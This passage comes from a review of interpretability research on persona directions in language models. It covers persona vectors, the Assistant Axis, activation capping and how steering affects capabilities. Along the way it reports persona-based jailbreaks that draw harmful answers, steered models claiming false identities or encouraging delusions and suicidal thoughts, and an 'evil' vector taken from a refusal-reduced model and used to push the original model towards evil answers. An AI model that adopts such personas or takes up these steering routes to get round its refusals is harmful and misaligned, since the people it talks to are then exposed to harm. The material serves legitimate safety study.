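Speech networks also represent the same property of the previous, current and next phone separately. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for information about neighbouring phones in single frames. To find a direction for whether the previous phone was voiced (pronounced with the vocal cords vibrating, like "d" but not "t"), they averaged the frames that followed a voiced phone and subtracted the average of those that followed an unvoiced one. They did the same for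 the current and next phone, and for seven other phonetic properties.

The study found that the directions for different positions were close to perpendicular in all three networks it tested. It suggests that the networks need this arrangement, because if "voiced" had the same direction in every position, nothing in the frame would show which phone was voiced. But neighbouring phones are not independent. For example, English words can begin with "st" but not "zt". Independence therefore can't be the only reason a network gives two things separate directions. A network may also separate things that it has to tell apart to make its predictions. The study measured angles and did not test whether removing one position's directions would leave the others intact.

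### Conditions that favour success

Taken together, the theory and the speech experiments suggest that factors are easiest to separate under these conditions:

- Labels, matched pairs or the design of the system supply information about which split is the right one.
- The data includes most combinations of the two factors, and neither factor predicts the other well.
- The examples vary every aspect of the factor to be removed and keep the other factor fixed.
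- The code is large enough for its own factor and has little room for anything else.
- One factor has much the same effect on the activations whatever the value of the other.
- The factor has a limited set of values, all of which appear in the data used to find its directions.

Speakers and phones largely meet the second condition, because almost anyone can pronounce almost any phone of their language. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when two factors are less independent. In Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, the *tone* of a syllable (its pitch pattern) distinguishes one word from another, and some tones occur more often with certain phones. At the end of a syllable, the mutual information between tone and phone was 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in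 Thai, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (completely dependent). The tone and phone directions were closest to perpendicular in Mandarin and furthest from it in Thai. The independence hypothesis predicts this order, but three languages are too few to establish the hypothesis, and Gubian and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive.

Naowarat and colleagues found a similar result in text for gender and profession, two factors closer to persona. They used BERT's activations for short biographies of people in 28 professions. Removing the profession directions with LEACE raised the error in predicting a person's gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A likely reason is that many professions have far more men than women, or the reverse. Removing the gender direction raised the error in predicting profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. Someone who ran only the second test would have concluded that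 gender and profession hardly overlap. Likewise, even if editing a persona leaves a benchmark score intact, editing the skill might still change the persona.

The last condition is the hardest for speakers to meet. In the HuBERT test, the 39 phones were the same in all parts of the data, and removing about as many directions cut phone accuracy from 87.8% to 29.6%. But the speakers were new, and speaker accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 54.3%. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any factor that has an open-ended list of values, such as faces or the world's languages. Persona is surely another, since nobody can list all the characters a language model might play, and directions learned from a few hundred of them may miss what distinguishes a new one.

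## How are persona directions found, and what do they capture?

Speech researchers can find speaker directions in recordings that come with speaker labels. Nobody has a similar archive of a language model's personas, so researchers make one. They tell the model to play different characters, ask it questions and save its activations while it answers. The direction they get reflects everything that differs between the characters' answers, which is usually more than persona.

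### Subtracting one average from another

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, set out the usual recipe, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 under the name *persona vectors*. It relies on *system prompts*, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. For a trait such as "evil", five system prompts tell the model to show the trait and five tell it not to. The model answers the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 answers. The researcher averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each answer, then computes

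v = (average of h(x) over the answers x in T) − (average of h(x) over the answers x in N)

where h(x) is the average activation for answer x, T is the set of answers given under the trait prompts, and N is the set given under the other five. To test v, the researcher steers the model with it on 20 new questions. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

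Chen and colleagues also had a judge discard answers that didn't match their prompt, for instance a kind answer to an "evil" prompt. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) surveys several ways to find such directions. Among these, only Chen and colleagues' method uses text that the model itself generates, while the others run the model over fixed text.

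The data used to find persona directions are quite different from the best speech data. When two people read the same sentence, the words are identical, so a consistent difference between the recordings comes from the speakers. Two personas, however, give different answers to the same question. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who finds a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The evil character advises keeping the money and returning the empty wallet.

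Suppose, as a simplification, that each activation is the sum of a persona part p and a content part c. The recipe then gives

v = (p_T − p_N) + (c_T − c_N)

where each letter stands for an average over one set of answers. With parallel recordings the second bracket is zero. With personas, asking more questions removes differences that are specific to one question, but leaves those that recur. If the evil answers keep mentioning theft and harm, so will their average. The judge's filter may even enlarge the second bracket, because it keeps the answers whose text shows the trait most clearly. Some of this content arguably belongs to the persona, since a character's values affect what it recommends. But v also includes anything else that the answers under one set of prompts have in common, such as their subject, length or quality.

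### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied a similar recipe to hundreds of characters at once, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of another language model, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and had it write five system prompts for each.
2. They asked every role the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They wanted questions that different characters would answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"
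3. A judge sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it. Lu and colleagues kept the first two groups separate and dropped any group with fewer than ten responses.
4. They averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens in each group. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.
5. They subtracted the mean of all the role vectors and applied principal component analysis.

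The number of components that explained 70% of the variance among role vectors was 4 for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These are small numbers for vectors with thousands of entries, but each role vector is an average over many responses to the same questions, and averaging removed most of the variation between individual responses before the analysis. In ordinary chats, which keep that variation, the components explained only about a fifth to a third of the variance. Lu and colleagues also suspect their role list misses some dimensions of persona.

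The first component has fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles fall in nearly the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The later components are harder to interpret, and Gemma's third has almost nothing in common with the other models' third.

Lu and colleagues also collected 1,200 responses from each model as its ordinary self, either without a system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself". On the first component, the average of these responses lay almost at the end of the range that the roles covered. On the other leading components it lay well inside the range. They therefore defined the *Assistant Axis* as

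a = (average of the default responses) − (average of all fully played roles)

At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this vector and the first component was above 0.71 in every model.

The axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, the Assistant, but not which character it has become. Angel and demon prompts move Qwen about equally far from the Assistant, yet Qwen gives more harmful answers as the demon.

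The model's position on the axis also depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. In long simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in that position. Requests for code, edits and practical instructions kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own experience moved it away. They interpret this as the persona drifting, and the transcripts support that interpretation, because some of the models that had moved away encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. But an axis that partly encoded the topic would show the same pattern, so the case for the axis depends more on steering.

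### What steering along the axis does

The first steering test used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models normally play while still describing themselves as an AI. Lu and colleagues combined four system prompts per role with five questions such as "Who are you?" and added a multiple of the axis at every token. When they steered away from the Assistant, all three models took on other identities more often. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen", but under steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, while Llama took on both equally often. With stronger steering, the models tended to shift into a mystical, theatrical style.

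Another test used 1,100 *persona-based jailbreaks*, prompts that tell the model to play a character who would agree to a harmful request. Without steering, these prompts drew harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same requests without the character. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common, usually because the model responded to a harmless version of the request instead of refusing. Steering away from the Assistant made harmful answers slightly more common.

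So pushing the model's activations along the axis changes the identity the model states and the requests it helps with. But the tests don't show that the push changes only the persona. A vector that also encoded topic or style could pass both tests, and the theatrical prose suggests that strong pushes do change style.

Lu and colleagues tested only models that answer without reasoning at length first. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extends the difference-of-averages method to a reasoning model, with personas such as a strategic planner and an arbiter. In one example, steering towards the arbiter made the model settle on a solution and stop reasoning. With a persona like that, it is hard to separate how the model speaks from how it solves problems.

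### Are the directions there before assistant training?

Lu and colleagues fed the finished Gemma model's responses into its *base model*, the version from before assistant training, and repeated the analysis. The first three components closely matched those of the finished model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The researchers conclude that the axes probably come from the original training text. But both versions processed the same responses, which makes the match weaker evidence than it seems. Two networks that represent a text's content similarly would produce similar averages even if the base model had no tendency to play those characters.

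Steering gives better evidence that the axis already affects which kind of person a base model writes as. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two finished models, added it to base models and let them complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues had early versions of OLMo-3 write continuations about a character called Alex, described as either harmful or harmless, and computed the difference of averages from these continuations rather than from borrowed text. Usable directions for some traits appeared after only 0.22% of the original training. Directions from early versions could also steer the finished assistant, though those from later versions generally worked better. The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus.

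The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees, so directions that far apart can steer the same trait. The direction a researcher finds depends partly on the form of the examples. Descriptions, dialogues and stories about an evil Alex all gave vectors that made the model more evil, but each brought out somewhat different aspects of the trait.

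### Attention heads and subnetworks

Izawa and colleagues looked for the place where persona enters the residual stream. The attention step in each layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and add up their outputs. The team computed persona vectors before and after every attention and MLP step. In Qwen2.5-7B the vector turned sharply at the attention step of layer 20 and then kept nearly the same direction to the end. In Llama-3.1-8B this happened at layer 14. They then scored each head i in that layer by

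s_i = (head i's part of the persona vector) · (the persona vector of the whole attention step)

In each model, the same three heads, which the team calls *Style Modulation Heads*, scored highest for all six traits, which ranged from evil to humorous. Steering any one of these heads increased the traits, so the heads evidently don't each hold a particular character.

Izawa and colleagues tested whether Qwen needs such heads by telling it to show a trait and setting the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero. Trait scores fell steeply, while removing random heads had no such effect. But the team removed heads from layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn, so the experiment only partly supports the claim that three heads alone govern persona. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

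Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked in the weights instead. They ran a model on a small set of texts for one persona and gave each weight the score

S_ij = |w_ij| × A_j

where w_ij is the weight from input j to output i and A_j is the average size of input j on those texts. For each output they kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero. What remains is the persona's *subnetwork*. They tried this on the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, which combine four either/or scales such as introvert or extravert. With the best method and 60% of the weights removed, 75% of the conversions to a target type succeeded.

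The subnetworks for opposite ends of a scale differed in only 0.75% to 1.34% of the weights. Opposite personalities therefore share almost all their weights, and are less separate than the word "subnetwork" suggests. Conversions tended to fail on the scales with the smallest differences, with the model settling into a neighbouring type.

Ye and colleagues then restored the removed weights one matrix at a time. Restoring most attention matrices made little difference, but restoring one early MLP matrix moved the model from clearly "perceiving" (15 points to 4) to mostly "judging" (6 to 13). This seems to conflict with Izawa and colleagues, who found that steering MLP outputs hardly affected a trait. One possible reason is that Izawa's vectors come from system prompts, and attention carries information from a prompt into the answer, while Ye's subnetworks are given no such instruction. The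 two studies also used different models and different kinds of persona, so neither establishes a single location for persona.

### Which traits can be steered?

Most studies test a handful of traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait they recorded the judge's score without steering, B, and the average gain at the strongest setting, Δ. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

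- *natural*: B is at least 70 and Δ at most 10
- *steerable*: B is below 70 and Δ at least 10
- *intractable*: B is below 70 and Δ at most 10, or the recipe yields no usable direction

| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
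| Primary-school teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent carrying out tasks | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering hardly changed the agent traits, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, which were natural in both models. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy (flattering agreement) were among the traits it changed most. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out departures from what a model's training favoured.

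The data support a narrower conclusion. A trait that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points, so the definition of "natural" partly guarantees the result. The study didn't systematically test whether a push in the opposite direction would reduce these traits. It also had no control with random vectors of the same size, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. Such a control matters for a trait like hallucination because almost any large disturbance might make a model less accurate.

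A trait labelled "intractable" can still have a direction in the model. The table leaves out "evil" for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers, which left the recipe with nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues then computed the vector in a version of the model that other developers had trained to refuse less often. Adding that vector to the original model raised its evil score to 61.6.

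The traits aren't independent of one another either. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with each of the 171 possible pairs of general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits were steerable but ended up more than 20 points below the level they reached alone. *PERSONA* (2026) compares trait vectors and reports a cosine similarity of 0.75 between calm and dependable and 0.64 between outgoing and careless. It attributes these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text. Using such a vector to make a model more outgoing may also make it more careless, which could affect the quality of its work.

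### Holding the text fixed

Researchers can get closer to parallel recordings if they keep the text the same and change only its supposed author. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B write one answer to each question under a neutral prompt. The model then read that answer once after a prompt describing a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a careful, helpful writer. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so the difference in activations "cannot be a difference in what was said."

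Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and found a small set of main directions for each. On a scale where 1 means two sets span the same space, the sets for the four subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Nadaf built similar sets from prompts that changed the writing style or the topic. The directions shared by all four subjects overlapped by 0.18 with the style directions and 0.10 with the topic directions. So most of what the method found was neither style nor topic, as these prompts defined them. The overlap with style was still more than a hundred times the chance level. Adding the persona directions to the model while it answered questions made up to 45.4% of its answers broadly harmful, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

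This method separates speaker from text more cleanly than the others. Unlike in a parallel recording, though, neither the reckless writer nor the careful one produced the answer. The model is given the same answer twice and told each time that a different person wrote it. The contrast therefore captures the model's predictions about a writer, and only the steering test connects those predictions to how the model behaves. The two prompts also differ in wording, and the reckless writer gives worse advice, so the contrast includes quality as well as character. Nadaf tested only this model.

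Reading the activations before the model answers is a simpler way to keep answers out of the average. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reads them at the last token of a prompt that assigns the role. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, use the same maths problems with and without a persona instruction. They repeat the erasure step of amnesic probing until a classifier can no longer detect the instruction. The erased directions form a set instead of a single vector.

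Scaling activations along these directions in Llama-3-8B reduced emoji use by 54% or increased it by 71%, compared with 17% and 30% for a difference of averages. Refusal barely changed. The two methods differ in how they apply a direction as well as how they find it, because the first multiplies the activation already present along the direction, while the second adds a fixed vector. Since the first method also averages over the whole prompt, its classifier may detect the words of the instruction rather than the persona they produce.

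Even activations from before the answer contain subject matter. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They had the model play a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and looked mainly at the tokens between the user's message and the reply. The characters kept many of the Assistant's features and added others. Some of the added features related to tone, such as childlike or gritty, and others to subject matter, such as animals, teaching or heavy machinery. In the deepest layer they studied, 26 subject features were active for the characters and 7 for the Assistant. Because such features are active before the model starts its reply, leaving the answers out of the average doesn't remove subject matter from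 the persona direction.

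## Does moving a persona direction change what the model can do?

A persona direction usually includes some subject matter and style as well as character, so moving a model along it could disturb the model's other abilities. Experimental results range from no loss at all, reported by Lu and colleagues, to text that makes no sense, which Izawa and colleagues found in a model that still scored normally on a test of knowledge.

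Four more studies fall in between. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that introduced persona vectors in 2025) adjusted individual neurons linked to personality traits. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) steered models that were answering school questions, and *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered one model towards 50 behaviours. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) steered refusal, bias and hallucination instead of personas, but measured side effects on the widest range of tests. In the model names below, B stands for billions of weights.

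| Study | Edit | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Keep the model near the Assistant | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers, no loss on four benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues | Raise or suppress neurons for five traits | Eight models, 0.5B to 14B | Better instruction following, worse reasoning |
| Izawa and colleagues | Add a persona vector, at several places | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge score steady while text collapses |
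| Wu and Henriksson | Add or subtract a persona vector | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b | Much worse answers at 4B, little change at 32B |
| Bas and Novak | Add a vector for each behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence of 49.3, against about 88 with prompts |
| Siu and colleagues | Steer refusal, bias or hallucination | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Reasoning barely moves, social behaviour moves most |

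### Holding a model near its usual persona

Lu and colleagues' method, *activation capping*, edits an activation only when it has moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the activation is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the activation to 5. If the activation is at 7, the minimum is 0, so the activation stays there.

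The team tried four values of τ and many ranges of layers. For each setting, they measured how often the models gave harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks and how well they did on samples from four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions, 541 problems), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, 1,400), GSM8K (school mathematics, 1,000) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence, 171). The best setting capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ at about the Assistant's average position. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the benchmark scores, and a few settings raised some scores slightly.

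Lu and colleagues used these same benchmarks to help choose the setting. When researchers try many settings and keep one that shows no loss, its good score is probably partly luck, and new questions would give a fairer estimate. They did test the chosen setting on a few new, long conversations, but they checked those for harmful behaviour rather than lost ability. The benchmark samples are also too small to reveal minor damage. With 1,400 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way.

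Another reason to expect similar scores is that most benchmark questions are practical or technical requests, which already keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis. The cap therefore probably made only small corrections while the model was doing sums or recalling facts. This is useful for developers, because an edit that acts only when needed does less damage, but it also means that the benchmarks mostly tested the model when the edit was changing little. EQ-Bench may be the exception, and Lu and colleagues included it because they suspected that capping would weaken the "soft skills" it tests.

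Capping also keeps the model's trained persona, so it doesn't test whether the model can take on a different one and work equally well. When Lu and colleagues steered the model strongly away from the Assistant persona, the quality of its output fell.

### Effects that every persona shares

Chen and colleagues pushed models towards new personas based on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they compared how often each neuron in the MLP steps was active on texts high and low in the trait. They sorted the neurons with a large difference into a high set and a low set. To make the model more extraverted, for example, they raised the activity of the high set and suppressed the low set, and they did the reverse to make it less extraverted. They compared the ten resulting personas with the unedited model on six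 benchmarks.

All ten personas raised IFEval scores, by an average of 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points across four models with 7B to 9B parameters. All ten also lowered scores on BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning problems, in every model. Low extraversion lowered BBH scores the most, by an average of 39.5 points, from about 62% without editing to about 22%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that personas change how a model processes a task. But if high and low openness both make a model worse at reasoning, openness can't be the whole explanation. One way to see this is to split the two effects into a part that they share and a part that depends on the trait:

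shared part = (Δ_high + Δ_low) / 2
trait part = (Δ_high − Δ_low) / 2

where Δ is the change in accuracy from the unedited model. On IFEval, the average effects of all ten personas lie within 4.2 points of each other. The trait part is therefore at most 2.1 points in either direction, while the shared part is at least 10.9. Nearly all of the improvement comes from something that opposite personalities have in common, and the most obvious candidate is the intervention itself.

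The trait has a larger effect on other tests. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, high openness scored 11.2 points above low openness, and high extraversion scored 10.4 points above low extraversion. Low neuroticism scored 1.9 points above high neuroticism. These gaps are better evidence that the persona matters, but they aren't conclusive. The two ends of a trait use the neurons differently, and one end may disturb the model more.

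Chen and colleagues compared their personas only with the unedited model, and not with a model in which randomly chosen neurons were disturbed equally. Their results therefore can't show how much of the loss on BBH any similar disturbance would cause. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran this kind of control for traits. They steered OLMo-3 with a random vector of the same size as the persona vector, and with a vector computed after randomly swapping the labels on the examples. Neither control changed the trait scores much, while the persona vector's effect was 3 to 10 times as large, so the trait depends on the particular direction. Repeating the test with a reasoning benchmark would show whether the damage to reasoning also depends on the direction.

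The unedited 14B model scored 41.4% on IFEval, below the unedited 7B model's 44.6%, although it was far better at reasoning and mathematics. Something about the set-up, such as how the models formatted their answers, may have lowered the unedited scores, and editing the neurons may have fixed that problem. In that case, the gain on IFEval would be weak evidence of a change in the ability to follow instructions.

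Chen and colleagues also propose choosing a persona for each question, based on which personas solved the most similar earlier question. They report that this raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of expert science questions, from 42.0% for the best fixed persona to 52.3%. But they count a question as solved if any of the recommended personas would answer it correctly, and several attempts at a multiple-choice question raise the score even when they are guesses. The test also had only 44 questions. On BBH and GSM8K, the method did slightly worse than the best fixed setting, which for this model was no persona.

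### Opposite pushes on the same task

Wu and Henriksson steered models in both directions along seven traits, such as evil to good and hallucinating to factual. The models wrote short answers to ten school prompts in science and English. Another language model, GPT-5.2, graded the answers, and Wu and Henriksson converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1.

All seven pushes towards the supposed opposite of a trait lowered Qwen3-4B's grades, and those towards "serious" and "factual" were among the most harmful. A vector that really made a model more factual should not make it worse at science questions. Wu and Henriksson conclude that steering often disrupts the model instead of changing its style in a controlled way. The failures included invented evidence, contradictions and planning notes that appeared in the answer, so the graders were not just reacting to an unusual tone.

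When the steered models did the grading, however, the same study found that the direction of the push clearly mattered. Models pushed towards evil or rudeness gave lower grades, and those pushed towards goodness or optimism gave higher ones. In gpt-oss-20b, the "hallucinating" push raised the average grade by 0.142 and the "factual" push lowered it by 0.101. By the formula above, the shared part is about 0.02 and the trait part about 0.12. The push also changes how well the model grades, since a grader that becomes more generous to everyone is no longer accurate.

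*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) also found gains and losses that depended on the trait. It steered the Big Five traits using sparse autoencoder features and tested the models in social situations. Extraversion improved teamwork and expressive skill but made the models worse at managing details, while openness improved creativity but lowered performance on structured tasks. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce this mixture of gains and losses. So there is evidence for both explanations, and a drop on a single benchmark isn't enough to tell which one is responsible.

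### A knowledge test can miss incoherent text

Izawa and colleagues tested the steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of knowledge across many subjects. For five of the six traits, the score fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the models' written answers had become incoherent. The score fell further for hallucination.

Their sample answers show how quickly this can happen. They told Qwen2.5-7B to be humorous or a defeatist "loser", and then pushed it further in the same direction. The table gives the judge's scores, out of 100, for one question about recycling and one about a missed deadline.

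| Strength of push | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

At a strength of 2.0, the advice on recycling had become a string of fragments joined by the word "like", but the defeatist answer was still readable. The safe strength therefore depends on the trait.

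MMLU probably misses this because each answer is a single letter, so the score changes only if the push alters which letter the model ranks first. In a long answer, the model predicts each word from the ones before it, including any strange ones, so errors can build up. The model also always took its most likely token on MMLU, but for the written answers it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, which gives odd words more chances to appear.

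IFEval requires longer answers, and its scores did fall, but only modestly and at stronger pushes than those that reduced coherence. A program checks its answers for features such as length or format, and nonsense can pass some of these checks. *Perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to the unsteered model, was no better as a warning because it had no clear relationship with coherence.

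The coherence score has the opposite weakness. A fluent answer full of mistakes could pass, since according to the judge's instructions "an answer that is completely incorrect could still score 100", so a researcher needs both kinds of test. The judge may also penalise the persona itself, since the humorous answer scored only 78.3 before any push. Human judges agreed with this judge on 91.7% of comparisons, but each comparison paired a clearly coherent answer with a clearly incoherent one. The agreement therefore supports the finding of a collapse but is weaker evidence about small differences.

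Which method looks safest also depends on the test. Izawa and colleagues compared steering the residual stream with steering the three attention heads that contribute most to persona. They scored each method by the average trait level it could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the score was 17.8 for steering at the usual place in the residual stream and 60.7 for steering the three heads. Steering the heads scored best in 20 of 24 comparisons across both models. But when the team amplified traits, steering the residual stream generally preserved MMLU and IFEval scores better.

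The other evidence that the heads are separate from knowledge is that switching them off removed the persona and left MMLU scores unchanged. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because switching off random heads also left the scores unchanged. A model can apparently lose a few heads of any kind without a measurable effect on this test.

### Side effects outside reasoning

Siu and colleagues measured many side effects with a single score. If y_d is the result on test d before steering and y′_d the result afterwards, the *entanglement* over n tests is

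entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² )

where the sum leaves out the tests for the behaviour that the researchers meant to change. Squaring counts gains and losses alike and gives large changes extra weight. If three tests don't move and a fourth falls by 20 points, the entanglement is 10 points, whereas the average change is 5.

Average entanglement for reasoning was below 2%, whichever behaviour was steered. The largest effects, which exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, were on social behaviour, such as flattering the user or claiming human traits, and on moral and political judgement. Steering against hallucination shifted political views to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Many of these behaviours belong to the persona, so steering one part of the persona seems to have mainly affected other parts of it.

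This is encouraging for anyone who wants to edit a model's character without reducing its ability, but there are two caveats. The reasoning score rests mainly on multiple-choice questions, which may share MMLU's weakness. Siu and colleagues also discarded in advance any settings that substantially changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions (a KL divergence above 0.1), so the edits they tested were already known to leave ordinary behaviour mostly unchanged. When they removed this screen, steering of refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

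They also tried steering only on prompts that resembled a set of target examples. For refusal, this worked as well as steering on every prompt. Activation capping also benefits from intervening only in some cases, but its trigger is the activation's position on one axis, not the subject of the prompt.

### How hard to push, and by what method

A weak push may leave the model's abilities intact because it hardly changes the persona, so it is more useful to compare methods that produce an equally strong persona. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that as the strength increased, the trait first rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question dropped steadily. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), which steered the features of a sparse autoencoder, also found that coherence dropped sharply once the push passed a threshold.

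Bas and Novak compared steering a model with prompting the same model to play a character. Averaged over all their tests, steering scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompting scored about 88 and 80. Most of the damage must come from steering rather than from the characters, because characters that were hard to write coherently should have lowered the prompting scores too. The steering averages may exaggerate the damage, though, if they include steering strengths that nobody would use in practice.

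How well steering produced the persona depended on what the persona required.

| Behaviour | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak take this to mean that steering changes dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. But the model does know about Marie Curie, because a prompt brings those facts out. The vector just didn't make the model use them. They also steered only one layer, and another might have worked better for these characters.

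Better methods do considerably less damage to the text. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares how strongly different methods can express a trait while coherence stays at 80. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed push along the difference of averages reached 49.8, while the best method, which imitates the effect of a prompt on the activations, reached 99.1. In Qwen2.5-7B the gap was smaller, with scores of 74.8 and 87.2. Bas and Novak also found, for a vegan persona, that vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger pushes before the text deteriorated. Much of the damage in the simplest experiments therefore comes from crude methods and could be avoided. However, these comparisons measure coherence, and a method that keeps the text coherent could still make the model worse at mathematics.

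### Larger and newer models

Several results suggest that larger models are harder to damage. Wu and Henriksson found that pushing towards a trait changed the average grade, on a 0-to-1 scale, by 0.172 in Qwen3-4B and by 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. Of the 14 pushes, 13 had a statistically significant effect in the smaller model and none did in the larger one.

Model size may not be the only cause. The team multiplied every persona vector by 2.0, but the same multiple can affect one model much more than another, depending on the lengths of the vectors and activations. They also did not measure how strongly the steered answers showed each trait, so the 32B model may have kept its quality because its persona barely changed. Size alone also does not explain the results for gpt-oss-20b, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Its overall sensitivity was between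 those of the other two models, but steering it towards evil lowered its grades by 0.443, the largest drop in the study.

The 32B model's shifts also differed between tasks, averaging 0.105 on English prompts and 0.010 on science prompts. Gains and losses on different English prompts must therefore have partly cancelled out in the overall average. With only ten answers per prompt, some of the English shift could be chance. In the 4B model, the average shifts were 0.261 for English and 0.070 for science. Wu and Henriksson suggest that open-ended questions leave more room for a persona to affect the argument and the choice of evidence, which would explain why tests with a single right answer show less damage.

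Chen and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen2.5. The effects on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7B and close to noise at 14B, while the effects on IFEval were large at every size. The small effects in the smallest models are weak evidence that the edit preserves capability, because a model that solves only 12% of BBH problems has little room to get worse. The 14B model's stability is stronger evidence, because it started at 78% and had the most room to fall. But it is a single model, and the paper gives no trait scores to show that the edit changed its personality as much as it changed the others'. GPQA doesn't help with the comparison, because all eight models scored between 23% and 31% on it, where guessing would give 25%.

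Izawa and colleagues also steered two newer and larger models. In Gemma-3-12B, coherence held up even when the trait was strongest. In Qwen3-30B, another mixture-of-experts model, the damage depended on which layer they steered.

Models that reason at length before answering are less predictable. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* describes an attempt to improve MMLU-Pro answers by pushing models towards or away from particular personas at particular points in their reasoning.

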